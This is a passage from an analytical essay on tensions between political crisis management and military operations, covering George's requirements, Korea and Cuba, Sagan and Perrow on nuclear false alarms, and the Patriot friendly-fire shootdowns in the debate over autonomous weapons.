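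George distinguishes "gross military capabilities" from "usable options". A president may have hundreds of bombers but no way of using them that he is willing to order, because he wants an operation to serve his diplomacy as well as destroy its target. The Air Force's plan for 500 sorties over Cuba was a gross capability. George identified, from accounts of the missile crisis, "as many as seven criteria" that Kennedy and his advisers evidently used to compare military options.

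Military operational logic covers what commanders need to protect their forces and win if fighting starts, such as speed, concentration, surprise and freedom to act. George describes a "quick, decisive" strategy that follows this logic and that military leaders generally prefer. They argue that ample force, applied early and without too many political constraints, can end a conflict before it spreads. The Soviet army crushed the Hungarian revolution this way in 1956, and Israel defeated its neighbours this way in 1967. North Korea tried it against the South in 1950 and failed.

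The first column of the table quotes George's seven requirements. He did not write the last column, which contrasts each requirement with operational logic.

| George's requirement | What the leader wants | What the commander may lose |
|---|---|---|
| "Presidential control of military options" | To authorize each step and change plans as events unfold | Speed; if communications fail, he may have no orders at all |
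| "Pauses in military operations" | Time for the opponent to read signals and answer them | The initiative, while the enemy reinforces or hides |
| "Clear and appropriate demonstrations" | Moves that show resolve and match his stated aim | Surprise, since a demonstration works only if the enemy sees it |
| "Military action coordinated with political-diplomatic action" | Moves that fit the latest offer | The choice of moment, such as a day of clear weather |
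| "Confidence in the effectiveness and discriminating character of military options" | Small, accurate uses of force that work | Concentration; a small force is easier to defeat |
| "Military options that avoid motivating the opponent to escalate" | To do no damage that the opponent must answer at once | The chance to hit the weapons that threaten him most |
| "Avoidance of impression of resort to large-scale warfare" | To show that he is still looking for a diplomatic solution | Early reinforcement, which he would need if war came |

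The requirements can also conflict with one another. An attack large enough to be effective may be large enough to force the opponent to respond. In October 1962 McNamara wanted any strike on the missile sites to include Cuba's air defences, which would have made the strike more likely to succeed but also made it look more like the start of an invasion.

George's list doesn't require leaving the opponent a way out, but his chapter *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, in the same book, treats doing so as part of Kennedy's success. Kennedy was "keenly aware" of the danger of backing Khrushchev into a corner. Later lists include this requirement explicitly. *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* (Cimbala, 2022) includes a face-saving exit among its four requirements, along with clear communication, less time pressure and an accurate view of the other side's intentions and forces. A commander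 may object that an opponent who withdraws in good order keeps his forces and can return with them.

### Korea and Cuba by George's standards

George's example of failure is Korea in November 1950. In October, President Harry Truman had approved orders telling General MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, to keep fighting if Chinese troops entered the war, as long as he judged that he had "a reasonable chance of success". The Chinese attacked around the end of October and then broke off contact. On 9 November Truman's National Security Council recommended negotiation, but Truman left MacArthur's orders in place. In mid-November MacArthur resumed his advance towards the Chinese border, and on the 25th China launched a full offensive.

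By George's count, Truman's government violated four of the seven requirements. It let the battlefield pause end before diplomacy could start, failed to coordinate the advance with its search for a settlement, sent a signal that contradicted that search, and gave China an urgent reason to escalate. George thinks the Chinese may have stopped fighting to let Washington reconsider. He allows that they may only have been following their guerrilla doctrine of withdrawing after an attack, in which case Washington missed less of an opportunity.

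Truman knew what he had told MacArthur, so he had not overlooked a routine. He had delegated a decision while Chinese intervention was still hypothetical, and he did not take it back when China intervened. He later defended this by saying, "You pick your man, you've got to back him up."

George thought the blockade of Cuba met the requirements much better than an air strike would have. It let Kennedy start the confrontation without immediately using force, keep personal control of what American forces did, and give Khrushchev time to change his mind. But it could not remove the missiles already on the island, which intelligence specialists at first expected to be ready in about ten days. Soviet crews could keep working on the sites while Khrushchev deliberated, so pauses can have disadvantages for political leaders as well as for commanders.

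A president who wants to stay in control of a crisis divides his options into small steps and spaces them out, as Kennedy did with the preparations for an invasion. George also noticed that in a long crisis the president may use up the small steps and have only large ones left.

### An admiral told to wait

The military risk of a pause depends on where the forces are when it begins. In a hypothetical example, an admiral's ships lose contact with a hostile submarine 30 nautical miles from his aircraft carrier. He wants to hunt it or move away. The president, who has just sent the other government a peace offer, orders him to stay where he is and do nothing that looks like preparing to attack.

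An exchange of messages between the two governments takes three hours. The submarine can travel quietly at 6 knots, and its torpedoes have a range of 6 miles. After t hours, it could be anywhere in a circle of radius 6t miles around the point where the ships lost it. The area of that circle is

π × (6t)² ≈ 113 × t² square nautical miles

| Hours of waiting | Exchanges of messages completed | Area where the submarine could be (square nautical miles) | Closest it could be to the carrier (nautical miles) |
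|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 113 | 24 |
| 2 | 0 | 452 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,018 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 1,810 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 2,827 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4,072 | 0 |

The diplomats can complete one exchange every three hours. Doubling the wait doubles the number of exchanges but quadruples the area the admiral would have to search. The carrier is out of the submarine's range during the first exchange, but for the last two hours of the second, the submarine may be close enough to sink it.

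Suppose the president thinks a second exchange has a 20 percent chance of settling the dispute, and the admiral thinks the submarine has a 1 percent chance of attacking in each hour when it could be in range. Waiting from the third hour to the sixth then brings a 20 percent chance of a settlement and about a 2 percent chance of an attack on the carrier. The president may think the wait is worth the risk, especially if hunting the submarine could start the war he is trying to prevent. The admiral is responsible for several thousand sailors and may not know that a second exchange is coming.

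The president could have removed most of the conflict by ordering the admiral not to attack but letting him move. The carrier could then have sailed away from the submarine at 12 knots. The submarine could not have caught it without making more noise, and the diplomats would still have had their six hours. The remaining drawback would have been political, because the other government might have taken the carrier's departure for a retreat.

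In a similar case, Bouchard found that the White House restricted the movements of the American Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 to avoid sending the Soviet Union a misleading signal. Soviet ships and submarines meanwhile kept the American carriers within range of their missiles. Soviet naval doctrine heavily emphasized striking first, and American tactics called for destroying ships and submarines before they could launch. American officers used the name "D-day shootout" for the battle that might follow. Bouchard concludes that the restriction made the fleets' closeness more dangerous. Restraint can therefore invite the attack that leaders hope to avoid if it leaves forces exposed and the other side knows it, although no attack came in 1973.

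### Ordinary operations that threaten nuclear forces

George's sixth requirement assumes that leaders can tell which operations would push an opponent to escalate. Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) suggests that this is hard even when commanders do only what they have trained to do. It considers a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union in the seas north of Norway. NATO navies would have wanted to destroy Soviet attack submarines there before they could reach the Atlantic and sink supply ships. The Soviet Union kept many of its nuclear missile submarines in the same waters, and NATO crews could not reliably tell one kind of submarine from the other. As submarine losses rose, Soviet leaders might have concluded that NATO was destroying their ability to retaliate, and faced pressure to use the missiles while they still had them.

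In his later book, Posen extended the argument to war on land and in the air. Air forces usually begin a campaign by destroying radars and anti-aircraft missiles so their bombers can get through safely. The same attacks would have damaged the Soviet Union's ability to detect a nuclear strike. Majalla's *Beijing's Nuclear Option* applies similar reasoning to China, which has intermingled its nuclear and conventional forces, so a large American campaign against the conventional forces would probably threaten the nuclear ones too.

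Either commander in these cases can escalate the crisis without disobeying anyone or making a mistake. The officer who attacks the radars is protecting his pilots, and if the president forbids it, more of them will die. The president can weigh those deaths against the risks of the attack only if somebody has told him what else the radars do. Posen argued in 1982 that leaders have to recognize these pressures in advance and guard against them.

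No such war has taken place, so the argument rests on an analysis of forces and plans. A government that sees its nuclear forces shrinking might also choose to stop the war, since using nuclear weapons would invite retaliation. But Posen's case requires only that military plans create a pressure that leaders did not intend, not that escalation be likely.

### Lebow's doubts

Richard Ned Lebow, another political scientist, doubted that leaders could manage nuclear crises at all. His 1987 book *Nuclear Crisis Management: A Dangerous Illusion* describes three routes from a crisis to war. In pre-emption, one side attacks because it believes the other is about to. In loss of control, forces or officials do things that leaders do not want. In miscalculated escalation, a leader takes a step that he wrongly expects the opponent to tolerate.

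Lebow thought American officials had wrongly concluded from the missile crisis that skilful signalling and close control from the top could keep a confrontation safe. He believed the main dangers were vulnerable weapons, vulnerable command systems and rigid war plans, all of which exist before a crisis begins. A president who discovers during a crisis that his command centres could not survive an attack cannot fix this by pausing at the right moment. Lebow therefore wanted leaders to change forces and plans in peacetime and to put more effort into preventing crises.

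George wrote that belief in flexible responses and crisis management may have had a "beguiling effect" on the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, encouraging them to enter conflicts without soberly asking whether the stakes justified the risks. He also warned that the effort to make force a refined instrument "eventually breaks down if pushed too far".

Lebow's criticism is persuasive as a warning against confidence in crisis management, but less so as a case against the techniques themselves. Governments will still get into crises, and they can handle them better or worse. Truman could have changed MacArthur's orders in November 1950, and McNamara did recall the second U-2 in October 1962. Neither step required the crisis to be fully manageable.

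### How often the conflict was serious

Bouchard tested the problem on eight cases. Four were the crises between 1958 and 1973, and the others were incidents involving single ships or small groups of them: the reported North Vietnamese attacks on American destroyers in the Tonkin Gulf, the Israeli attack on the intelligence ship USS *Liberty*, the North Korean seizure of another, USS *Pueblo*, and the Iraqi attack on the *Stark*. He looked for three tensions in each case:

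- **Aims:** between the needs of diplomacy and the needs of military operations.
- **Control:** between leaders' need to direct events and commanders' need to react instantly.
- **Readiness:** between a force's political mission in the crisis and its readiness for war.

| Case | Aims | Control | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | moderate | minor | serious |
| Cuba, 1962 | serious | serious | serious |
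| Tonkin Gulf, 1964 | minor | minor | minor |
| Arab-Israeli war, 1967 | moderate | moderate | minor |
| *Liberty*, 1967 | minor | minor | minor |
| *Pueblo*, 1968 | minor | minor | moderate |
| Arab-Israeli war, 1973 | serious | serious | moderate |
| *Stark*, 1987 | minor | minor | minor |

Of the 24 ratings, 13 are minor, 5 moderate and 6 serious. All the serious ratings come from three large crises, and only Cuba was rated serious on all three counts. Bouchard found that tension over control grew with the size and length of an operation and was greater when leaders feared war. The conflict therefore tends to be worst in the crises where George's requirements matter most. The ratings are one naval officer's judgments about the American side, and none of the crises led to war between the United States and its opponent.

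The Taiwan Strait crisis shows what a moderate rating can mean. Chinese artillery had cut off the island of Quemoy, which the Nationalist government on Taiwan held. The most efficient way to supply the garrison was to carry cargo in American ships escorted to the beach. But if the Chinese had fired on those ships, the United States would probably have attacked the guns and airfields on the mainland. American ships were therefore not allowed to make these deliveries, and the American and Nationalist navies had to improvise other ways of landing supplies under fire. Bouchard thought the restriction prudent.

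Military commanders often wanted what their civilian leaders wanted. Despite the quarrel in Flag Plot, the admirals who ran the 1962 quarantine at sea did not find civilian control unreasonably burdensome and understood why it was needed. Bouchard blames much of the anger in Washington on McNamara's personality and management style. When Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty* in 1967, the commander of the Sixth Fleet responded before Washington could direct him. He limited his forces in ways that suited American policy, and President Lyndon Johnson approved his actions.

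Agreement between leaders and commanders can be dangerous too, because it removes a check on their decisions. In the Tonkin Gulf crisis there was little tension between them because everyone from the White House down favoured retaliation. The main strain came when the White House wanted confirmation of a second North Vietnamese attack, and the delay threatened the surprise of the air strikes. Historians now think the second attack almost certainly never happened. Bouchard warns that when the whole chain of command thinks alike, people may lose their usual scepticism about first reports.

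### Errors that come from control

Political leaders can also cause trouble by controlling too much, as the restrictions on U-2 flights over Cuba showed in September 1962. In October the White House took direct control of naval operations without consulting the military first, and it told the Joint Chiefs too little about its diplomacy. Bouchard points out that the Chiefs did not need details of the secret messages to Moscow, but knowing Kennedy's diplomatic aims might have helped them foresee which operations would interfere with those aims.

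Close control also depends on information. George warned, in a passage that Cimbala quotes, that an "exceedingly large number of often complex standing orders" comes into effect when a crisis begins, and that leaders may not learn of some critical ones in time to fit them into their strategy. Cimbala adds that an enemy could now plant software that destroys or alters messages during a crisis. A president who insists on approving every move could then lose all control at once, whereas one who had given his commanders clear limits beforehand would still have some influence.

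### What planning can change

Part of the conflict is inherent in crisis management. Bouchard traces all three tensions to its essence, "placing political constraints on military operations". Such constraints will almost inevitably prevent commanders from doing some useful things. In the submarine example, planning cannot eliminate the time governments need to think between messages, or make the submarine stop in the meantime.

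But governments could have prepared for several of the worst conflicts between crisis management and military operations. They can write orders that forbid an attack without forbidding movement, and tell commanders what the diplomacy is meant to achieve. Before a war, staff can identify the radars and submarines whose loss would alarm a nuclear opponent. The US Navy can practise handing control of a unit to the White House and back, which nobody had rehearsed in 1962. Planners can also prepare small military options, though each one takes training time away from the operations needed in a large war.

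Planning helps least when two forces are already within missile range of each other, as they were in the Mediterranean in 1973. Any restriction on movement then exposes the fleet immediately, and lifting the restriction may alarm the other side. The president has more options earlier, when he decides how close to send the ships.

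## Whether routines make crises safer

Critics of military routines mostly study cases in which a routine caused trouble. But armed forces also have procedures whose only purpose is to stop mistakes from spreading, and outsiders rarely hear about it when these work. If such procedures prevent more escalation than other routines cause, then routines make crises safer overall.

A two-person rule, for example, requires two officers to agree that an order to launch a nuclear missile is genuine and to act together, so one frightened or mistaken officer can't start a war alone.

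Confirmation rules, such as the American requirement in calm times that both satellites and radars detect missiles, screen out errors that affect only one kind of sensor, as Barrett explains in *False Alarms, True Dangers*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the satellites wrongly show an attack on one day in 100 and the radars on one day in 200. Officers who relied on the satellites alone would see three or four false attacks a year. If the errors are independent, both systems would be wrong on the same day only once in 20,000 days, or about 55 years.

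Drills help people under stress. Someone who has practised responding to an alarm can ring the right officer without stopping to think, and so has attention free to notice anything odd about the alarm. Simon valued habit because it frees attention in this way.

There is evidence that these safeguards filter out errors. Barrett and colleagues report that between 1977 and 1983, American officers held 43 to 255 low-level conferences a year about possible missile launches. Each year, either none or two reached the next level, where a second kind of sensor usually seemed to confirm the launch. Nobody knows of one that reached the top level, where the president would decide whether to retaliate.

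The worst of these alarms came on 9 November 1979, when displays at four American command centres showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked with the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing, and ended their conference after six minutes. The displays had been showing simulated attack data. According to the National Security Archive, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was about to telephone President Jimmy Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that new procedures then kept training tapes off the main system.

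In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made the same displays show random numbers of missiles. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers checked the raw sensor data and again found no launch. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control (National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*). Neither alarm came during a confrontation like the one in 1962, when officers would have needed less evidence to report an attack.

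### Two theories of dangerous organizations

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. One of them, high-reliability theory, holds that a well-designed organization can be much more dependable than the people in it. In *More Will Be Worse*, a later chapter on the spread of nuclear weapons, Sagan lists the theory's three main strategies: building in redundancy (back-up devices and second checks), learning by trial and error, and training and disciplining members until safety becomes part of their culture. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) adds that the people closest to a danger need the authority to respond to it.

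The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and argued that organizations will eventually have serious accidents if their systems meet two conditions:

- **Interactive complexity:** the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily understand.
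- **Tight coupling:** steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack for stopping or trying something else.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a lecturer who misses a class can give it next week. A nuclear force on alert is both complex and tightly coupled, because its warning systems, communications and weapons depend on one another and its commanders may have only minutes to act.

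The theories disagree most sharply about redundancy. On 24 November 1961 the Strategic Air Command lost every link to NORAD, the North American air defence command, and to the three radar stations that watched for Soviet missiles. Its bomber crews started their engines. The links were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. A B-52 flying near the radar station at Thule, Greenland, radioed the station and reported that nothing had happened. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, includes the incident in a list of false alarms that mostly follows Sagan's book.

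One back-up failed because it wasn't really separate. Another, the B-52 mission at Thule, worked but created a new danger. On 21 January 1968 a B-52 on that mission caught fire and crashed seven miles from the base with four thermonuclear bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion would have caused the base's bomb alarm to show an attack and silenced both the base's radio and the bomber. Sagan found that nobody at the Pentagon or the Strategic Air Command's headquarters had imagined such a crash.

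Sagan added organizational politics to Perrow's theory. Senior officers have an incentive to blame operators, since punishing an operator is easier than changing a procedure and protects the officers' own reputations. Operators know this and hide their mistakes, so the organization loses the information it needs to learn from them.

### What caught the false warnings of October 1962

Sagan's strongest evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis. These four cases follow the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list.

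| Date and place | What went wrong | What caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October, Duluth, Minnesota, and Volk Field, Wisconsin | A guard shot at a figure on a fence and set off sabotage alarms; wrong wiring at Volk Field sounded the horn for nuclear-armed fighters to take off | People: a call to Duluth exposed the error, and a car reached the runway in time to stop the aircraft |
| 26 October, Moorestown, New Jersey | Radar operators saw a Titan II test missile from Florida that nobody had told them about | Procedure: they plotted its course and found it would not hit the United States |
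| 28 October, morning, Moorestown | Operators confused a test tape and a passing satellite with a missile from Cuba about to hit near Tampa, Florida | Time: the moment of impact passed without an explosion |
| 28 October, afternoon, Laredo, Texas | A newly opened radar station took a satellite for two missiles over Georgia | Time again: no impact followed, and NORAD gave the report little credence |

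The figure on the fence at Duluth was a bear, but the pilots at Volk Field believed that war had started because they knew there would be no practice alerts at DEFCON 3. That rule should have prevented confusion, but it removed their best reason to doubt the alarm. Sagan explains in Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* that each fighter carried one man, and only his determination and training kept him from using a nuclear weapon.

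At Moorestown on October 28, the safeguards failed almost completely. Rechecking the data appeared to confirm the attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Other radars that should have contradicted the report were not operating, and the facility that normally warned operators about passing satellites had taken on other work for the crisis. The outcome was partly luck, because waiting to see whether Tampa exploded was a sensible response to one reported missile but would have been much harder with a hundred.

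Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana bypassed the two-person rule. Sagan writes that they rigged their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them independently, and that someone altered the evidence before an investigation after the crisis. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation gives a more innocent explanation, that officers kept the launch equipment and codes together in the silo because no guards were available to move them from their usual separate storage. In either version, a single operator could have launched a missile. Nobody caught this error, and a launch was avoided only because no operator attempted one.

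Sagan found that commanders learned little from such incidents. They did not change the procedures behind the Moorestown tape, the Malmstrom rigging or the missile test at Vandenberg. In August 1962 a nuclear-armed B-52 strayed within 300 miles of Soviet airspace, and the Air Force decided to move the route. But the orders had not gone out by October, so bombers flew the old route around the clock throughout the crisis. In 1979, seventeen years after Moorestown, simulated data again fooled officers.

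But commanders did learn something from the Titan II launch, and ordered that radar stations be told of test launches in advance. Two days later, a different combination of events fooled Moorestown's operators, as Perrow would have expected.

Katzenstein (2025) reports in *The Missiles of 1962* that Sagan found strong evidence for both theories but sided with normal accidents because organizations resisted learning from their mistakes. Sagan also thought leaders had set the military an impossible task by wanting weapons that would always fire on order and never fire otherwise. Milan, in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, quotes Sagan's conclusion that the commands carried out this task "with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

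The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that confirmation rules work well in calmer times. But the alert of October 1962 weakened several safeguards by rushing new equipment into service and taking staff away from routine checks. This seriously weakens the claim that routines make crises safer, because leaders need those routines most in a crisis.

### Stanislav Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet warning centre outside Moscow. A new satellite system reported an American missile launch and then four more. Katzenstein writes that the alerts passed all but one of 29 security checks and carried the highest reliability rating. Petrov's radar support team had no data to confirm the launches. He correctly decided that the alarm was false. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles.

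The false alarm, its cause and Petrov's judgment are well established. His reasoning is known mainly from interviews he gave years later, in which he called the decision a "50–50" guess. Katzenstein says Petrov did nothing and disobeyed his instructions to report the launch. In some interviews, Petrov said he did call his superiors but told them the alarm was false. He received a reprimand, officially for a mistake in the logbook.

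It is also unclear how close Petrov came to preventing a war. Katzenstein describes a simple protocol under which the Soviet Union would have retaliated. But Barrett and colleagues treat the alarm as roughly equivalent to a mid-level American one, which would have left further decisions to other officers and Soviet leaders. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that data from a single source could never have led to a launch. Petrov may have prevented a frightening meeting in the Kremlin. The Soviet Union had shot down the Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and its leaders might have been unusually ready to believe the worst.

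High-reliability theorists can cite Petrov as an expert close to the danger who used his judgment. He wanted evidence from radar and doubted that the Americans would attack with only five missiles, reasons close to the purpose of a confirmation rule. But if the 29 checks all examined the same satellite data, they gave much less protection than 29 independent checks would have. Another officer might have followed the written instruction, so the outcome depended on who happened to be there, as it did with Arkhipov on B-59.

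### When units stop following the written rule

Petrov knew he was departing from procedure, but units can also depart from it so gradually that nobody notices. Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, called this "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of an accident over northern Iraq.

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft belonged to an operation that protected Iraqi Kurds and enforced a no-fly zone. Written orders required fighters to check the zone for Iraqi aircraft before anyone else entered it. Over almost three years, helicopter crews had become used to entering earlier on short trips, and their local commanders accepted this. Inside the zone, the crews also kept using a radio frequency and an identification code meant for flights outside it. The fighter pilots relied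 on the written orders and believed that no friendly aircraft could be ahead of them.

Snook argues that planners write rules for occasions when every unit depends on the others. On ordinary days the units seldom meet, and each adjusts the rules to suit its own work. New arrivals learn the adjusted rules as normal. This becomes dangerous when the units suddenly have to work together, because each expects the others to follow the original rules.

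*Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes how the final check also failed. A second pilot was meant to confirm the identification independently, but he could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot then assumed that the other had identified them correctly. If each pilot had a 10 percent chance of error, both would be wrong 1 percent of the time if they judged independently, but 10 percent of the time if the second simply trusted the first.

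Katzenstein writes, for example, that the launch code for the Minuteman nuclear missiles was eight zeros for almost twenty years, although a 1962 presidential order had called for a more secure system. The Air Force has denied using such a code. If Katzenstein is right, a president who trusted his own order would have been wrong about how secure the missiles were.

The Black Hawk accident did not escalate a conflict, because both sides were American. But it shows that a researcher who reads only the orders may blame a rule the unit had stopped following.

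### The inference problem

No nuclear war followed any of these events. According to Blair (2014), one declassified document lists at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents, yet no weapon detonated fully on American soil. This record is consistent with both high-reliability theory, which allows small failures if someone catches them, and Perrow's normal accident theory, which sets no date by which a disaster must happen. High-reliability theorists can credit the safeguards, while Perrow's supporters can credit luck.

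Twenty peaceful outcomes are better evidence about the risk of disaster than the three worldwide alerts, but they are still weak evidence. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of 20 incidents had carried a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of surviving them all would have been 82 percent. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, it would have been 98 percent. Someone who initially thought these two estimates equally likely should now give the safer one a probability of only about 55 percent. The peaceful outcomes are stronger evidence against much higher risks, since at 1 in 10 the chance of surviving all 20 would have been 12 percent.

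It is even harder to estimate what leaders would do if they received a convincing false warning. Barrett and colleagues count one such case, in January 1995, when Russian radars mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible attack and President Boris Yeltsin received his nuclear briefcase. He did not launch. Starting from the assumption that every probability p of a launch is equally likely, they use this one case to weight each value of p by

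2(1 − p)

The average of that distribution is one third. They found no cases of a warning during a crisis, so the average for that situation stays at one half. Both figures mostly reflect a lack of evidence.

Researchers can learn more from the steps before a disaster. If high-reliability theory is right, a mistake should become rarer after an organization discovers it, and independent safeguards should catch most of the rest. If Perrow is right, fixing one fault should leave others that combine in new ways, and some of the added safeguards should cause accidents themselves. How narrowly a safeguard succeeded also matters. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs failed, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, held. Katzenstein reports that the same type of switch failed more than twenty times over the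 next two decades.

A fair test would also compare the daily rate of errors on alert with the rate in ordinary times. Four false warnings are known from four days of October 1962, but historians have searched those days far more thoroughly than any others, so the high count may not mean that errors were more frequent on alert. The comparison needs complete logs, including alarms dismissed in seconds, but units sometimes falsify their records, as at Malmstrom. It also needs Soviet logs, which are mostly closed. Toton, in a chapter from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, proposes using the close calls of 1962 to test mathematical models of how deterrence might fail, but cautions that the models' practical value is still unknown.

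Engineers have questioned whether the successes of other organizations would carry over to nuclear forces. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the conclusions of high-reliability research have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* says nuclear command systems have been highly reliable and safe, but recommends removing unnecessary complexity to keep them so. That recommendation fits Perrow's argument that complexity contributes to accidents, though he was less confident that such systems are safe.

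## Autonomous weapons as fixed routines

Stanislav Petrov could call the 1983 missile warning false because Soviet procedure still required an officer to pass it on. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once somebody has activated it, so nobody is in Petrov's position when it fires. A missile that a pilot locks on to a particular tank is not autonomous, however well it steers, because the pilot selected the target. A ship's gun is autonomous if its crew has set it to fire automatically at any incoming missile.

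Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, would call that gun merely automatic, because defences of this kind repeat programmed actions within tight limits, usually against missiles and shells. They reserve "autonomous" for weapons that will search open terrain for long periods and attack vehicles or people, though they accept that many systems fall in between.

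People can also supervise a weapon that fires on its own and stop it if they object. Engineers call this having a human "on the loop", and it resembles the Navy's command by negation.

### The argument

Several writers have compared autonomous weapons with the rigid military plans of the past. Put together, their case has five premises:

1. People set the weapon's behaviour in advance.
2. The weapon has no sense of the political situation. It cannot take account of a peace offer that arrived an hour ago.
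3. It may be out of contact with its commanders.
4. It acts faster than leaders can review what it is doing.
5. It will meet weapons whose behaviour someone else has set.

On this view, an autonomous weapon is a standard operating procedure with the human discretion removed. If so, it has the dangers of the routines of 1962 but no officer like Arkhipov or Perroots who could hold back.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

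The best-documented evidence comes from Patriot, an American air-defence system. Its computer tracks and classifies targets, but in 2003 its crews still decided whether to launch. On 22 March that year, in the first days of the Iraq War, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent a request for an identification code and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without the pilot or navigator knowing. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

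The screen wrongly labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile because the programmed criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and an aircraft descending to land fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to match the missiles Iraq had. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

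On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The computer had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The Board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, but no such attacks came. In thirty days Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

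The system did well against the nine missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Its error rate was also low, at two aircraft in 41,000 sorties. But because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, two of the eleven targets in the Board's account, or 18 percent, were friendly.

The Tornado's destruction supports the premises that people fix the behaviour in advance and that a weapon may be cut off. It fits the conclusion less well, since the Patriot crew's discretion made no difference. American investigators found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, some of the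 officers' skills in tracking other aircraft had "atrophied". An army can therefore lose most of the benefit of human judgment even with people at the controls.

### What a soldier adds

Soldiers often have no more information about the diplomacy than a machine does. The Turkish pilots in 2015 did not know whose plane they were firing at. But a soldier may hear the news or, like Petrov, notice something odd that the rules don't cover.

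Human discretion can also make things worse. General Grechko had Anderson's U-2 shot down against Pliyev's order. A battery that could not launch without a code from Pliyev would have had to let the plane go. Similarly, the *Vincennes*'s own data showed that the aircraft it shot down was climbing. A machine programmed never to fire at a climbing aircraft would have held its fire, although someone would have had to write that rule beforehand.

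Altmann and Sauer report that supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that a machine can let the other side shoot first, because it feels no fear and has no instinct to save itself. If the captain's calculation from the *Vincennes* case is applied to an unmanned ship and only lives count, the ship should fire only if an attack is certain, because waiting puts nobody aboard at risk. A navy may not accept this, because it also wants to keep the ship and whatever the ship is protecting.

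Whether commanders lose contact with an autonomous weapon depends on its design. In 1962 McNamara had a second U-2 recalled by radio, and an operator can likewise recall a drone while the link works. But Altmann and Sauer point out that much of the military appeal of autonomy is that it removes the need for a link, which an enemy can jam or hijack and which delays every response. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds that an adversary who doubts that anyone can call the machine off is hard to reassure.

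Designers must write a rule for what a weapon does when it loses contact, and that rule can be cautious or dangerous. A cautious rule could make a drone fly home. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built for nuclear war, had a more dangerous one. In most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it passed the authority to launch to local commanders. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

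Software weakens Allison's claim that people cannot substantially change a program in the situation that calls for it. Engineers could in principle narrow Patriot's criteria and send the new version to all 60 batteries at once. They would still have to test it, and a weapon out of contact would not receive it. A mistake in the new version would also affect every battery that received it, whereas human crews tend to make different mistakes. The captains of the *Vincennes* and the *Sides*, for example, judged Flight 655 differently.

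All this assumes that people wrote the weapon's rules. A weapon that learned its behaviour through training is harder to describe as a fixed routine, even if nothing about it changes after activation.

### Machine speed and the leaders' review

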